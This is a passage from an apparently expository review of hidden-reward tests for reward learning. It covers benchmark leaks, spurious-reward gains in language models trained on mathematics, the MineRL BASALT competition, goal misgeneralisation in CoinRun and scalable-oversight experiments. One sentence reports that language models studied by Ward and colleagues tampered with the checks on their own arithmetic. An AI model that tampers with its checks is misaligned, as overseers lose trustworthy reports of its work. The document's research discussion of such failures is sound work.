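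They also removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' true reward, because a person watching a clip can't see a torque. If the hidden score includes something the judge can't observe, an agent can learn everything in its feedback and still score badly.

### Agents that score well without any reward

Fixed episodes don't stop every leak of this kind. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games without any reward from the game. Each agent tried to predict what it would observe next and earned a reward equal to its prediction error, so it sought out situations it couldn't yet predict. Many of the agents still got good scores, even though the researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended.

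In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick the ball breaks. Each broken brick also leaves a pattern that the agent has seen less often. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. An agent rewarded for novelty therefore keeps the ball in play and breaks bricks, much like an agent rewarded for points. This overlap between novelty and score is probably common in commercial games, because designers tend to reward players with new things to see.

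The reward formula in some imitation methods favours survival. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an action came from an expert rather than from the agent. A common choice is to reward the agent with −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative. A discriminator that has learned nothing gives *D* = ½ everywhere, so the agent earns log 2 per step, or about 0.69*T* over an episode of *T* steps. It can then earn more by making the episode longer, whatever the expert did.

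In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues tried this constant reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent reached a true return of 1,000, about a third of an expert's. The usual Hopper reward includes one point for every step the robot stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still for a full episode would score about the same. If a new imitation method reaches a third of expert performance on Hopper, it may have taught the robot only to stand.

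*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites both results as reasons to distrust the standard practice of taking a reinforcement learning benchmark, removing its reward and scoring agents on it. Researchers built those benchmarks to be hard for agents that can see the reward, so they had no reason to make sure the environment revealed nothing about the goal.

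### Tuning on the hidden score

Hidden scores can also leak through the researcher's choice of which agent to publish. Suppose someone trains 20 versions of an agent with different settings, scores each on 100 games, and publishes the best one. That choice used 2,000 true returns, more than three times the 600 labels used by the agent that needed the fewest in the earlier table, yet the published agent's label count would include none of them. Without stored scores, a person would have had to judge all 2,000 games.

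Leike and colleagues ruled out such tuning for their gridworlds. Christiano and colleagues limited it by taking their settings from earlier work on ordinary reinforcement learning. They adjusted only one, a bonus that keeps the simulated robots exploring when the learned reward changes. Earlier researchers had chosen these settings on similar tasks while watching the true reward, so the settings still contain some information about it. That seems to give away much less than tuning on the test itself, but it means the same method might need more labels on a task nobody has worked on before.

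Konyushkova and colleagues reported the extra labels they used to choose among reward models. Wang and colleagues judged each method by its best point in training, which is a less obvious form of the same leak.

### Logs that already contain the answer

An offline agent can pick up what the task is from the fixed log it learns from. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the rewards in standard offline benchmarks with trivial ones and still got good policies on many of them. They concluded that those benchmarks were unsuitable for testing reward learning and identified a subset where the reward made a real difference.

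*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic: they give a low value to actions that don't appear in the log. Suppose every reward in the log is zero. All the recorded behaviour then gets the same value and leaving it gets a lower one, so the best policy is one that can stay within recorded behaviour for as long as possible. If the people who made the log recorded long stretches of competent walking and stopped recording whenever the robot fell, the agent can do that by walking competently. Li, Misra and colleagues found that agents could do well even when trained with the sign of every reward reversed.

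A high score on such a log is weak evidence that a reward model is good, since a useless one would have led to about the same score. Konyushkova and colleagues' robot arm results are better evidence. Plain imitation did much worse there than training with true rewards, so a learned reward could make a difference.

### Coin flips and mathematics

The best-known example of a score that rises without useful feedback comes from language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems separately with each of five rewards, keeping the rest of the training the same. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

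| Reward | When an answer earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | It matches a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It appears in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

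Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many of them were close to the right ones, so the training still rewarded mostly sound reasoning. That can't explain why random rewards helped. If most of the rewarded answers were correct, most of the unrewarded ones were too, and GRPO discourages those as strongly as it encourages the rewarded ones.

Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in how the model behaved before training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that change alone would have produced roughly half of the actual gain, raising the overall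 score to about 59.5%.

The same habit helped other models less. The next table shows how often each model used code before training, how accurate its answers were, and what happened when the researchers made it begin each answer by saying it would use Python.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when made to use Python, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
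| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

The gains from poor rewards also depended on the model family. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, even the one for wrong answers. The Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse, and OLMo2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, the majority-vote method, on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but often failed on the others.

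Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers combined the format reward with a rule against Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, as they had expected. But with the wrong-answer reward, the same rule made no difference on MATH-500 and reduced the gains on harder tests without eliminating them. The researchers suggest that training also encouraged other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

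### How a random reward can push in one direction

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a safety feature of GRPO, stops the pushes on each answer from cancelling out when rewards are random, even though the advantages then average zero. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers. Once a token (a word or part of one) has become 1 + ε times as likely as it was at the start of the batch, clipping stops the algorithm from pushing its probability higher. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The common token can gain 50 times as much probability, which favours whatever the model already tends to write.

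Their experiments partly support this. With clipping on, random rewards increased both the use of code and the score. When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, the runs didn't reproduce these increases over 650 training steps. But runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved by chance. Reward probabilities from 0.1% to 70% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, although at different speeds. At a probability of zero, every answer got the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model didn't change.

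Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. They derived limits on the size of the clipping effect and concluded it is too small to teach a model anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers more predictable, which sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. But they mention a study by Oertell and colleagues which found that random rewards don't reliably improve reasoning, can make it worse, and appear to work partly because of how researchers measure the starting model.

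### Had the model seen the test?

A simpler explanation is that the model had already seen the questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures were 0% and 2%.

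Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly made it worse. Shao and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same contrast. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions were written after the models' training data ends, training with rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

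Memory probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that it explains all of it. Long calculations use a narrower set of skills than competition problems, so a random reward could fail there because the model has no unused good habit to fall back on, not because it has nothing to remember. On the other side, Chen and colleagues also tested mainly on MATH-500, so their results would be more convincing if they held on new problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in this kind of training, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

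Some of the apparent gain may have come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, a fixed layout for questions and answers, made the untrained Qwen model much worse at MATH-500. Much of what looked like learning brought the model up to the score it could already reach without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that putting irrelevant text in the prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim that reinforcement learning improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model gets a few worked examples in its prompt.

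A more recent study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), uses random rewards as a measurement tool. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which either followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem or stood alone. The results differed sharply between the two conditions, though neither included a problem or any information about correct answers. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out behaviour the model already has, and that random updates sometimes strengthen it. On this view, a score under random rewards estimates how well a model can do without being told what is right.

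Clipping, memory and a badly chosen prompt can each raise a score when the reward contains no information. The same comparison with random rewards would detect any of them, so the dispute matters less to someone running a hidden-reward test.

### Minecraft without a score

Shah and colleagues thought that researchers should stop using games like Atari. In most Atari games there is only one sensible thing to do, and an agent that doesn't do it gets stuck or dies. People play Minecraft in many different ways, so an agent can infer little from the world itself about which goal the designer has in mind. In 2021 Shah and colleagues set up MineRL BASALT, a competition with four Minecraft tasks and no reward functions. Each task came with a short English description and a set of human demonstrations.

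The agent had to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up two animals of the same kind next to a village house, or build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Because it is hard to write a program that recognises a scenic waterfall, people watched videos of two agents doing the same task and chose the agent that did better. TrueSkill, a rating system much like the ones used in chess, turned these choices into scores.

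About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three teams, well above the −0.21 of the organisers' simple imitation agent. The winner, KAIROS, came first because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

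None of the top three teams collected human feedback while their agents trained. KAIROS combined imitation with hand-written rules and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The second team used only imitation. The third, NotYourRL, built a reward model much like that of Ibarz and colleagues. The team ran out of time to ask people for comparisons, so it generated them by rule. For instance, a human clip was always ranked above an agent's clip, and a late clip was ranked above an early one. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these preferences correctly on every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left the model out of its entry.

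The second competition, in 2022, provided a model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so agents could already navigate the game. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, also entered two expert players and an agent that acted at random. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Entry | Approach | Average score |
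|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | Hand-written scripts, image detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copies actions from the most similar moment in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Improved imitation | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward model trained on human comparisons | −0.36 |
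| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model | −0.38 |
| Random agent | – | −1.35 |

KAIROS and KABasalt followed the competition's intent most closely, and both won research prizes for it, but they finished slightly below plain imitation. People who knew how to build a house wrote GoUp's scripts for building walls, pillars and doors.

BASALT thus removes the leaks in the environment but allows a much larger one, because a team can put its own understanding of the task directly into the code. The organisers allowed almost any method, on the grounds that developers in the real world can use whatever works. This is a fair way to find out which agents can do the tasks, but it makes it hard to tell whether an agent learned from feedback.

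### What human judging gives up

Evaluating another agent with a stored game score costs almost nothing. The BASALT organisers expected human judging to cost about $100 per submission, so a modest experiment with ten methods and five runs of each would cost $5,000. They could therefore afford to judge only finished agents. In 2021 they also ran a public leaderboard on which volunteers compared agents during the competition. It collected too few comparisons to be reliable, and its final ranking was completely different from the official one. Contestants found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent, which is a drawback of preventing anyone from tuning on the hidden score.

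Human judging was also imprecise. In 2021, judges called about 80% of the comparisons a draw. TrueSkill estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 for a submission's score on one task. Averaging over four tasks reduces that to roughly 0.35, which is still larger than the 0.12 gap between first and third place. Shah and colleagues accept that another round of judging might have put the top three in a different order.

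The 2022 organisers hired more judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk and required them to explain each choice. After discarding 417 poor answers, they had 3,049 from 65 people. Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, though the change of judges may partly explain this. Scores still depend on which other agents took part, so 0.67 in 2021 is not comparable with 0.73 in 2022. But the two expert players give the 2022 scores a fixed reference point, and their results show that every agent was far from human skill.

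### Tests small enough to diagnose

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach to the same problem with *DERAIL*, a suite of small artificial tasks that each test one ability required for reward learning and imitation. A computer scores the tasks, so researchers can run them many times.

One pair of tasks tests for the survival bias that helped the agent in Hopper. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. It should keep going in the first version, where every step earns 1, and leave at once in the second, where every step earns −1. A method whose formula always favours long episodes passes the first version and fails the second. Hopper resembles the first version, so it can't reveal this bias on its own.

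Freire, Gleave and colleagues found that the results of common algorithms depended heavily on implementation details. They also used the tasks in *DERAIL* to find design flaws in a popular implementation of learning from comparisons. An agent could have scored well in Atari despite such flaws, and a low rank in Minecraft wouldn't have shown what they were. But a method can pass every task in the suite and still be useless in a larger environment, so *DERAIL* is better for finding out why a method fails than for showing that it works.

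### Controls for a hidden-reward test

Most of the leaks in this section would show up if researchers trained the same agent again with feedback that contains no information. The best version of this control keeps the real rewards but shuffles them among the episodes, so that their size and frequency stay the same. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends tests with spurious rewards as a routine diagnostic, along with several families of models. If *S* is the agent's hidden score, *S*₀ its score with shuffled rewards and *S*₁ its score with every true reward visible, a rough measure of what the feedback contributed is

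(*S* − *S*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

By the usual comparison, the majority vote in Shao and colleagues' experiment achieved 93% of the gain from correct answers. Measured from the random-reward run, it achieved 5.7 of a possible 7.7 points, or 74%. The format reward did worse than the random reward. The formula assumes that the two sources of improvement add up, which they may not. In a test like Yang and colleagues', where only some problems have answers, the matching control is to keep those answers and give random rewards on the other problems.

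A constant reward is a separate control, because it exposes agents that benefit from long episodes. It is useful in Hopper but not with GRPO, where equal rewards produce no training, so the control would never reveal a problem. Experimenters also need a run with no reward. For a game, that could be an agent that only seeks novelty. For a log of demonstrations, it is plain imitation, and for a language model, it is the model before reinforcement learning, given the best prompt anyone can find. Questions used to test a language model should also be newer than the model.

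Fixing the length of episodes and covering the score both change the environment, so researchers should make the same changes in the fully labelled comparison run. Otherwise the two runs will differ in more than their feedback. To avoid tuning on the hidden reward, researchers can choose their settings on other games, where they can look at the score freely, and then leave the settings unchanged for the test. If they need to tune on the test game, they should use only labels from the agent's budget and count every one.

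Another check is to keep the environment and change the goal. If an agent owes its behaviour to the feedback, different feedback should produce different behaviour. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. In Enduro, where the score rewards overtaking, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars. The one-legged robot from Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Neither a constant reward nor the standard Hopper reward would be likely to produce backflips. The new goals had no stored reward to compare against, so the researchers published videos instead of scores.

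## What can these tests show about learning human values?

Hidden-reward tests measure well the skills an agent would need in order to learn what people want. They are much weaker evidence that an agent with those skills would learn human values, because a game score is unusually easy to learn and has an exact formula for checking whether the agent learned it correctly.

### Three skills and an exact answer

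Christiano argued in his May 2016 essay that semi-supervised reinforcement learning lets researchers measure three skills: noticing when the agent's estimate of the reward no longer applies, acting well while unsure of the reward, and getting useful information from the overseer. In a game, each skill changes the hidden score, so it is more concrete than it sounds in a discussion of human values.

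Suppose a Space Invaders agent learns on the first level that explosions earn points, but on a later level most explosions are of its own shields. It might not notice the change and miss out on points by wasting shots, or it might notice but stop firing until someone explains. The log records both failures. An agent that asks for one label after hitting a shield and then goes back to shooting ships loses almost no points.

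The exact score also lets researchers tell whether the reward model was wrong. When a person rates an agent's essay lower than the model predicted, the prediction may have been wrong, or the person may have been tired. In a game, researchers can check the prediction against the log, and anyone who repeats the test five years later will get the same answer. The human judgments in the Minecraft competitions were less precise.

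### A benchmark built on beginners' play

In 2022, a user who writes only as P. on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, was surprised to find no standard public benchmark for value learning. P.'s collected comments, *All of P.'s Comments + Replies*, describe the simplest adequate benchmark. People who have never played a certain video game try to get the highest score they can, and play badly. The agent sees their screens and moves but not their scores. It then plays the game itself, still without seeing a score, and the experimenter ranks it by the true reward.

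The test needs games played by beginners, because an agent could do well by simply copying experts. To do well with beginners' games, it has to work out what the players were trying to do and then do it better. P. thought such a test would directly measure how much an agent loses by pursuing a proxy too far. P. argued that in most tasks that consist of writing text, a model can produce plausible nonsense about the effects of its actions, and the researcher may have no way of knowing.

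Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that most of this already existed. Papers on inferring rewards from video games routinely hide the score, although their demonstrations usually come from trained agents. Two public datasets, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay, contain recordings of people playing Atari games. He guessed that few researchers had used them because the field had lost interest in demonstrations. It had moved first to comparisons and feedback in words, and then from games to language models.

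Both were largely right. The ingredients exist, but P. wanted everyone to follow fixed rules, including using inexperienced players and preferably showing no score on the screen. Those rules matter because small details of an environment can reveal the task.

One of the papers on Chan's list shows how far the existing work was from P.'s test. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, gave their learner eight recorded games by an agent that had trained on the true reward. As in the imitation method GAIL, a discriminator estimates the probability *D* that a move came from the expert, but here the estimate has the form

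*D* = exp(*f*) / [exp(*f*) + π],

where π is the probability that the learner would have made the move, and *f* is the learned reward for making it. The learner trains to earn more of *f*. If it comes to play exactly like the expert, *f* settles at log π, *D* is ½ everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

In Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks with a paddle, the best versions scored about as well as the expert. In Enduro, the expert scored more than 400 points and the learners scored far fewer. They had learned that accelerating was good and could stay on the road, but they kept hitting other cars. An earlier form of the method, which used fewer samples of the learner's own play, scored zero, the same as random moves.

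A low score like this is hard to interpret. An Atari screen, after the usual processing, gives the network 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for even a complicated simulated robot. Tucker and colleagues blamed much of the trouble on unstable training, which has little to do with whether the goal was hard to infer. Their expert also made few mistakes, so even a perfect result would have been weak evidence about learning from people who play badly. Christiano and colleagues' agent had done better in Enduro with human comparisons, which may be part of why researchers moved on.

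P. also sketched a harder benchmark with two players. A separate program learns from recordings to imitate a human player, then replaces that person so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. The agent plays alongside the imitation and has to raise the human's score without seeing the rewards or the recordings. This is closer to what people want from an assistant. But the imitation may behave strangely when the agent does something that no partner did in the recordings, and an agent could learn to exploit that.

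Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluation project whose job advertisement had started the discussion, raised a more basic objection. She agreed that the benchmark was a reasonable way to get academics to work on value learning, but she didn't expect advanced AI to fail because it couldn't learn human values. She also expected the first powerful systems to have a lot of pretraining (early training on large amounts of existing data), so she didn't spend much time thinking about agents trained only by reinforcement learning. P. answered that a system's model of the world can contain knowledge of human values even if the system can't separate those values out and pursue them.

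Later evidence supports Barnes's objection. Ward and colleagues' language models tampered with the checks on their own arithmetic, even though they could probably tell that users want correct sums. But as P. answered, a hidden-reward test can still measure what an agent does, and knowledge that never affects the agent's play doesn't raise its score.

### How different is a score from a value?

Unlike a person's values, a game score is simple, fixed and computable. Points in an Atari game depend on a handful of events, and researchers often keep only the sign of each reward for training. A person choosing where to live weighs rent against distance from an elderly parent, and may not know how much extra rent they would accept to live closer.

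It is less convincing now than it was in 2016 to defend these tests, as people usually do, by saying that a method that can't learn what earns points in Space Invaders isn't ready for anything harder. An agent that learns Atari from pixels starts with no concept of a ship, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people care about before it receives any reward. A language model might easily fail a pixel test and still predict a person's wishes well. Comparisons between methods probably carry over to other tasks better than scores do. For example, the need for new labels as behaviour changes appeared in both Pong and the molecule builder.

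An experimenter could change the fixed score midway through training, for example by having the wrapper halve the value of enemy ships, and record how many labels the agent needs to adjust. This would directly test Christiano's first skill. But the programmer decides when that change happens and what it means. When a person's values change after a month with a persuasive assistant, somebody has to judge whether the assistant informed or manipulated them, and that can't be read from a log.

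Researchers can also make the score more complicated. Gao and colleagues used a large neural network as the true reward. Its judgements of language are far harder to write down than the rules of Pong, but a computer can still score any answer in a moment. The test still doesn't cover an overseer like Christiano's, who might spend an hour on one episode and later change her mind.

### Was it a mistake or a preference?

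A beginner in Enduro keeps driving into other cars. Most people watching would say that the player wants to overtake but isn't very good at it. A player who enjoys collisions and is skilled at causing them could drive in exactly the same way, and so could a player with no goal who likes holding down the accelerator.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't decide between such explanations. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy,

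π = *p*(*R*).

For every possible reward function *R*, some planner produces the person's policy π, such as one that ignores *R* and always outputs π. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem then implies that whatever the observer does to serve the person could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

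People usually settle such questions by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes *p* and *R* together, and found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do, and picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
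- The person gets −1 for whatever they happen to do, and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation, including the shortest, contains enough information to work out π. Building the three absurd explanations from π takes only a few more lines of code, so they can't be much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation also takes little code. The reversal turns a driver who wants to overtake and plans fairly well into one who hates overtaking but plans so badly that he keeps doing it.

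The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for unrelated goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include that difference and thousands like it. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture and support it mostly with informal arguments.

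Armstrong and Mindermann also wrote that their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A designer could build them into a program, and the two hoped that a small set would be enough for the program to infer the rest from data.

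In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees real rewards for some episodes, but this avoids the problem of separating values from mistakes only when a computer supplies those rewards. A person's rating is itself behaviour that can reflect both. The judge who penalised dying in Montezuma's Revenge may have cared about the character's survival or may have been wrong about what would help the agent to score. This question doesn't arise in experiments with computed labels, and even *B-Pref*'s faulty teachers make errors of a kind that the experimenter specified beforehand.

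P.'s benchmark would be useful for testing normative assumptions. Telling the players to maximise the score fixes *R*, so researchers could test one assumption at a time and see which one lets them recover the score from bad play. For example, they might assume that players get closer to their goal with practice, so the learned reward should rise from someone's first game to their twentieth.

Success in these tests would show only that a method can handle the errors beginners make in video games, which come mostly from slow reactions and not knowing the rules. Someone who puts off a medical appointment for three years is making a different kind of mistake, if it is a mistake, and a system that relies on an assumption suited to racing games might infer that the person wants to avoid doctors.

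### When more than one goal fits the rewards

Rewards can also leave the intended goal ambiguous even when they are plentiful and always correct. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On levels with the coin elsewhere, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

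The agents saw every reward in training, and all the rewards were correct. But the rewards fitted "go right" as well as they fitted "get the coin", and going right was easier to learn. Any number of further labels from the same levels would also have fitted "go right". This failure, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, is called goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues found a less clear-cut case in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training was consistent with either. In another maze task, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required one key. After training with few keys available, it was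 tested with many, and it collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

Demonstrations leave similar gaps. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent demonstrations in one setting and scores it in others that differ in controlled ways. Existing methods fitted the original setting too closely. Standard remedies taught them to ignore some changes in appearance, but that wasn't enough when the demonstrator's goal required substantially different behaviour. Scoring an agent only on the kind of level it trained on, as most of the Atari experiments did, would miss such failures.

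In CoinRun, a little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The maze required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a region around one corner, it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

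Both remedies depend on somebody guessing which two goals the agent might confuse. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to find the revealing levels automatically. A second program chooses the training levels, looking for those where the agent has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best policy.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages 0.99, so training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average can stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, the mouse will average only 0.1. A program that picks mazes to maximise regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the mouse's, would give this mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where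 its regret is 1, until it learned to look for cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.02 of the best possible result against such a program loses at most 0.02 on average in any mixture of the available mazes. In their grid experiments, real algorithms of this type were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, though some runs still went wrong.

The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels where the two goals call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that in practice rewards may be wrong in such cases. For human values, getting a reliable reward in these cases is most of the problem. A designer who forgot to specify what should happen when the cheese isn't in the corner probably hasn't written a correct reward for that case either, so a person would have to evaluate those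 levels.

### One question to a human, or many

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the right reward function in *CoinRun* from a single human answer. Their agent learned from rewards on ordinary levels, then recorded the first 50 steps of play on 50 levels with moved coins, where it saw no rewards. An algorithm called ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go right". A person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose "get the coin". The agent then trained on that reward function for 100,000 steps.

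| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

This is very close to what Christiano had in mind, because the agent learns mostly from unlabelled experience and gets the rest from the answer to a well-chosen question. Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved, which is too strong for an agent that still misses the coin in 28% of levels. They don't separate levels where it went the wrong way from levels where a monster killed it. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that researchers already knew were the relevant ones. With human values, there would be far more than two candidates, and a person might not be able to tell them apart by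 looking at pictures.

To ask a good question, an agent must notice that something has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun. The agent had learned to go right, but it could hand over control for a step to an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins. It did so when it was unusually unsure of its next action, or when a separate program flagged the screen as unlike those seen in training.

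Every version got the coin more often than an agent with no help. But the agents that relied on their own uncertainty mostly asked for help after they had reached the right-hand wall and found nothing there, and rarely when they passed the coin. Agents that asked at random moments did better than these, and about as well as the ones that looked for unusual screens, probably because random requests brought in the expert earlier. Some of the gain came from the expert's good play, since the agent learned nothing from the help.

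Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that saw the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the original agent's internal representation of the screen and asked more often when the coin was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the original agent's network didn't represent the coin at all. Since the coin had never affected the agent's reward, the network had learned to ignore it.

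This is a problem for Christiano's first skill, because an agent can't notice that its reward estimate has stopped applying if training has removed the relevant information from its representation of the world. The tests also didn't penalize the agent for asking the expert for help, so they don't show whether it would have asked under a realistic penalty.

### When the overseer knows less than the agent

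The experimenter in a hidden-reward test can always look up the right answer, but an overseer may not be able to. Christiano, for example, describes an evaluator who can't recognise a plagiarised painting. Making labels scarce doesn't reproduce this difficulty, because each label is still correct.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed testing the gap with a method called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than one group of people and less than another. On medical questions, for example, a model might know more than ordinary users but less than doctors. The users try to get good answers out of the model with whatever aids the researchers want to test, and the doctors then judge the results. The doctors' verdict corresponds to the hidden reward, since the users don't see it while they work.

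Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model. These people did substantially better than either the model or people working alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

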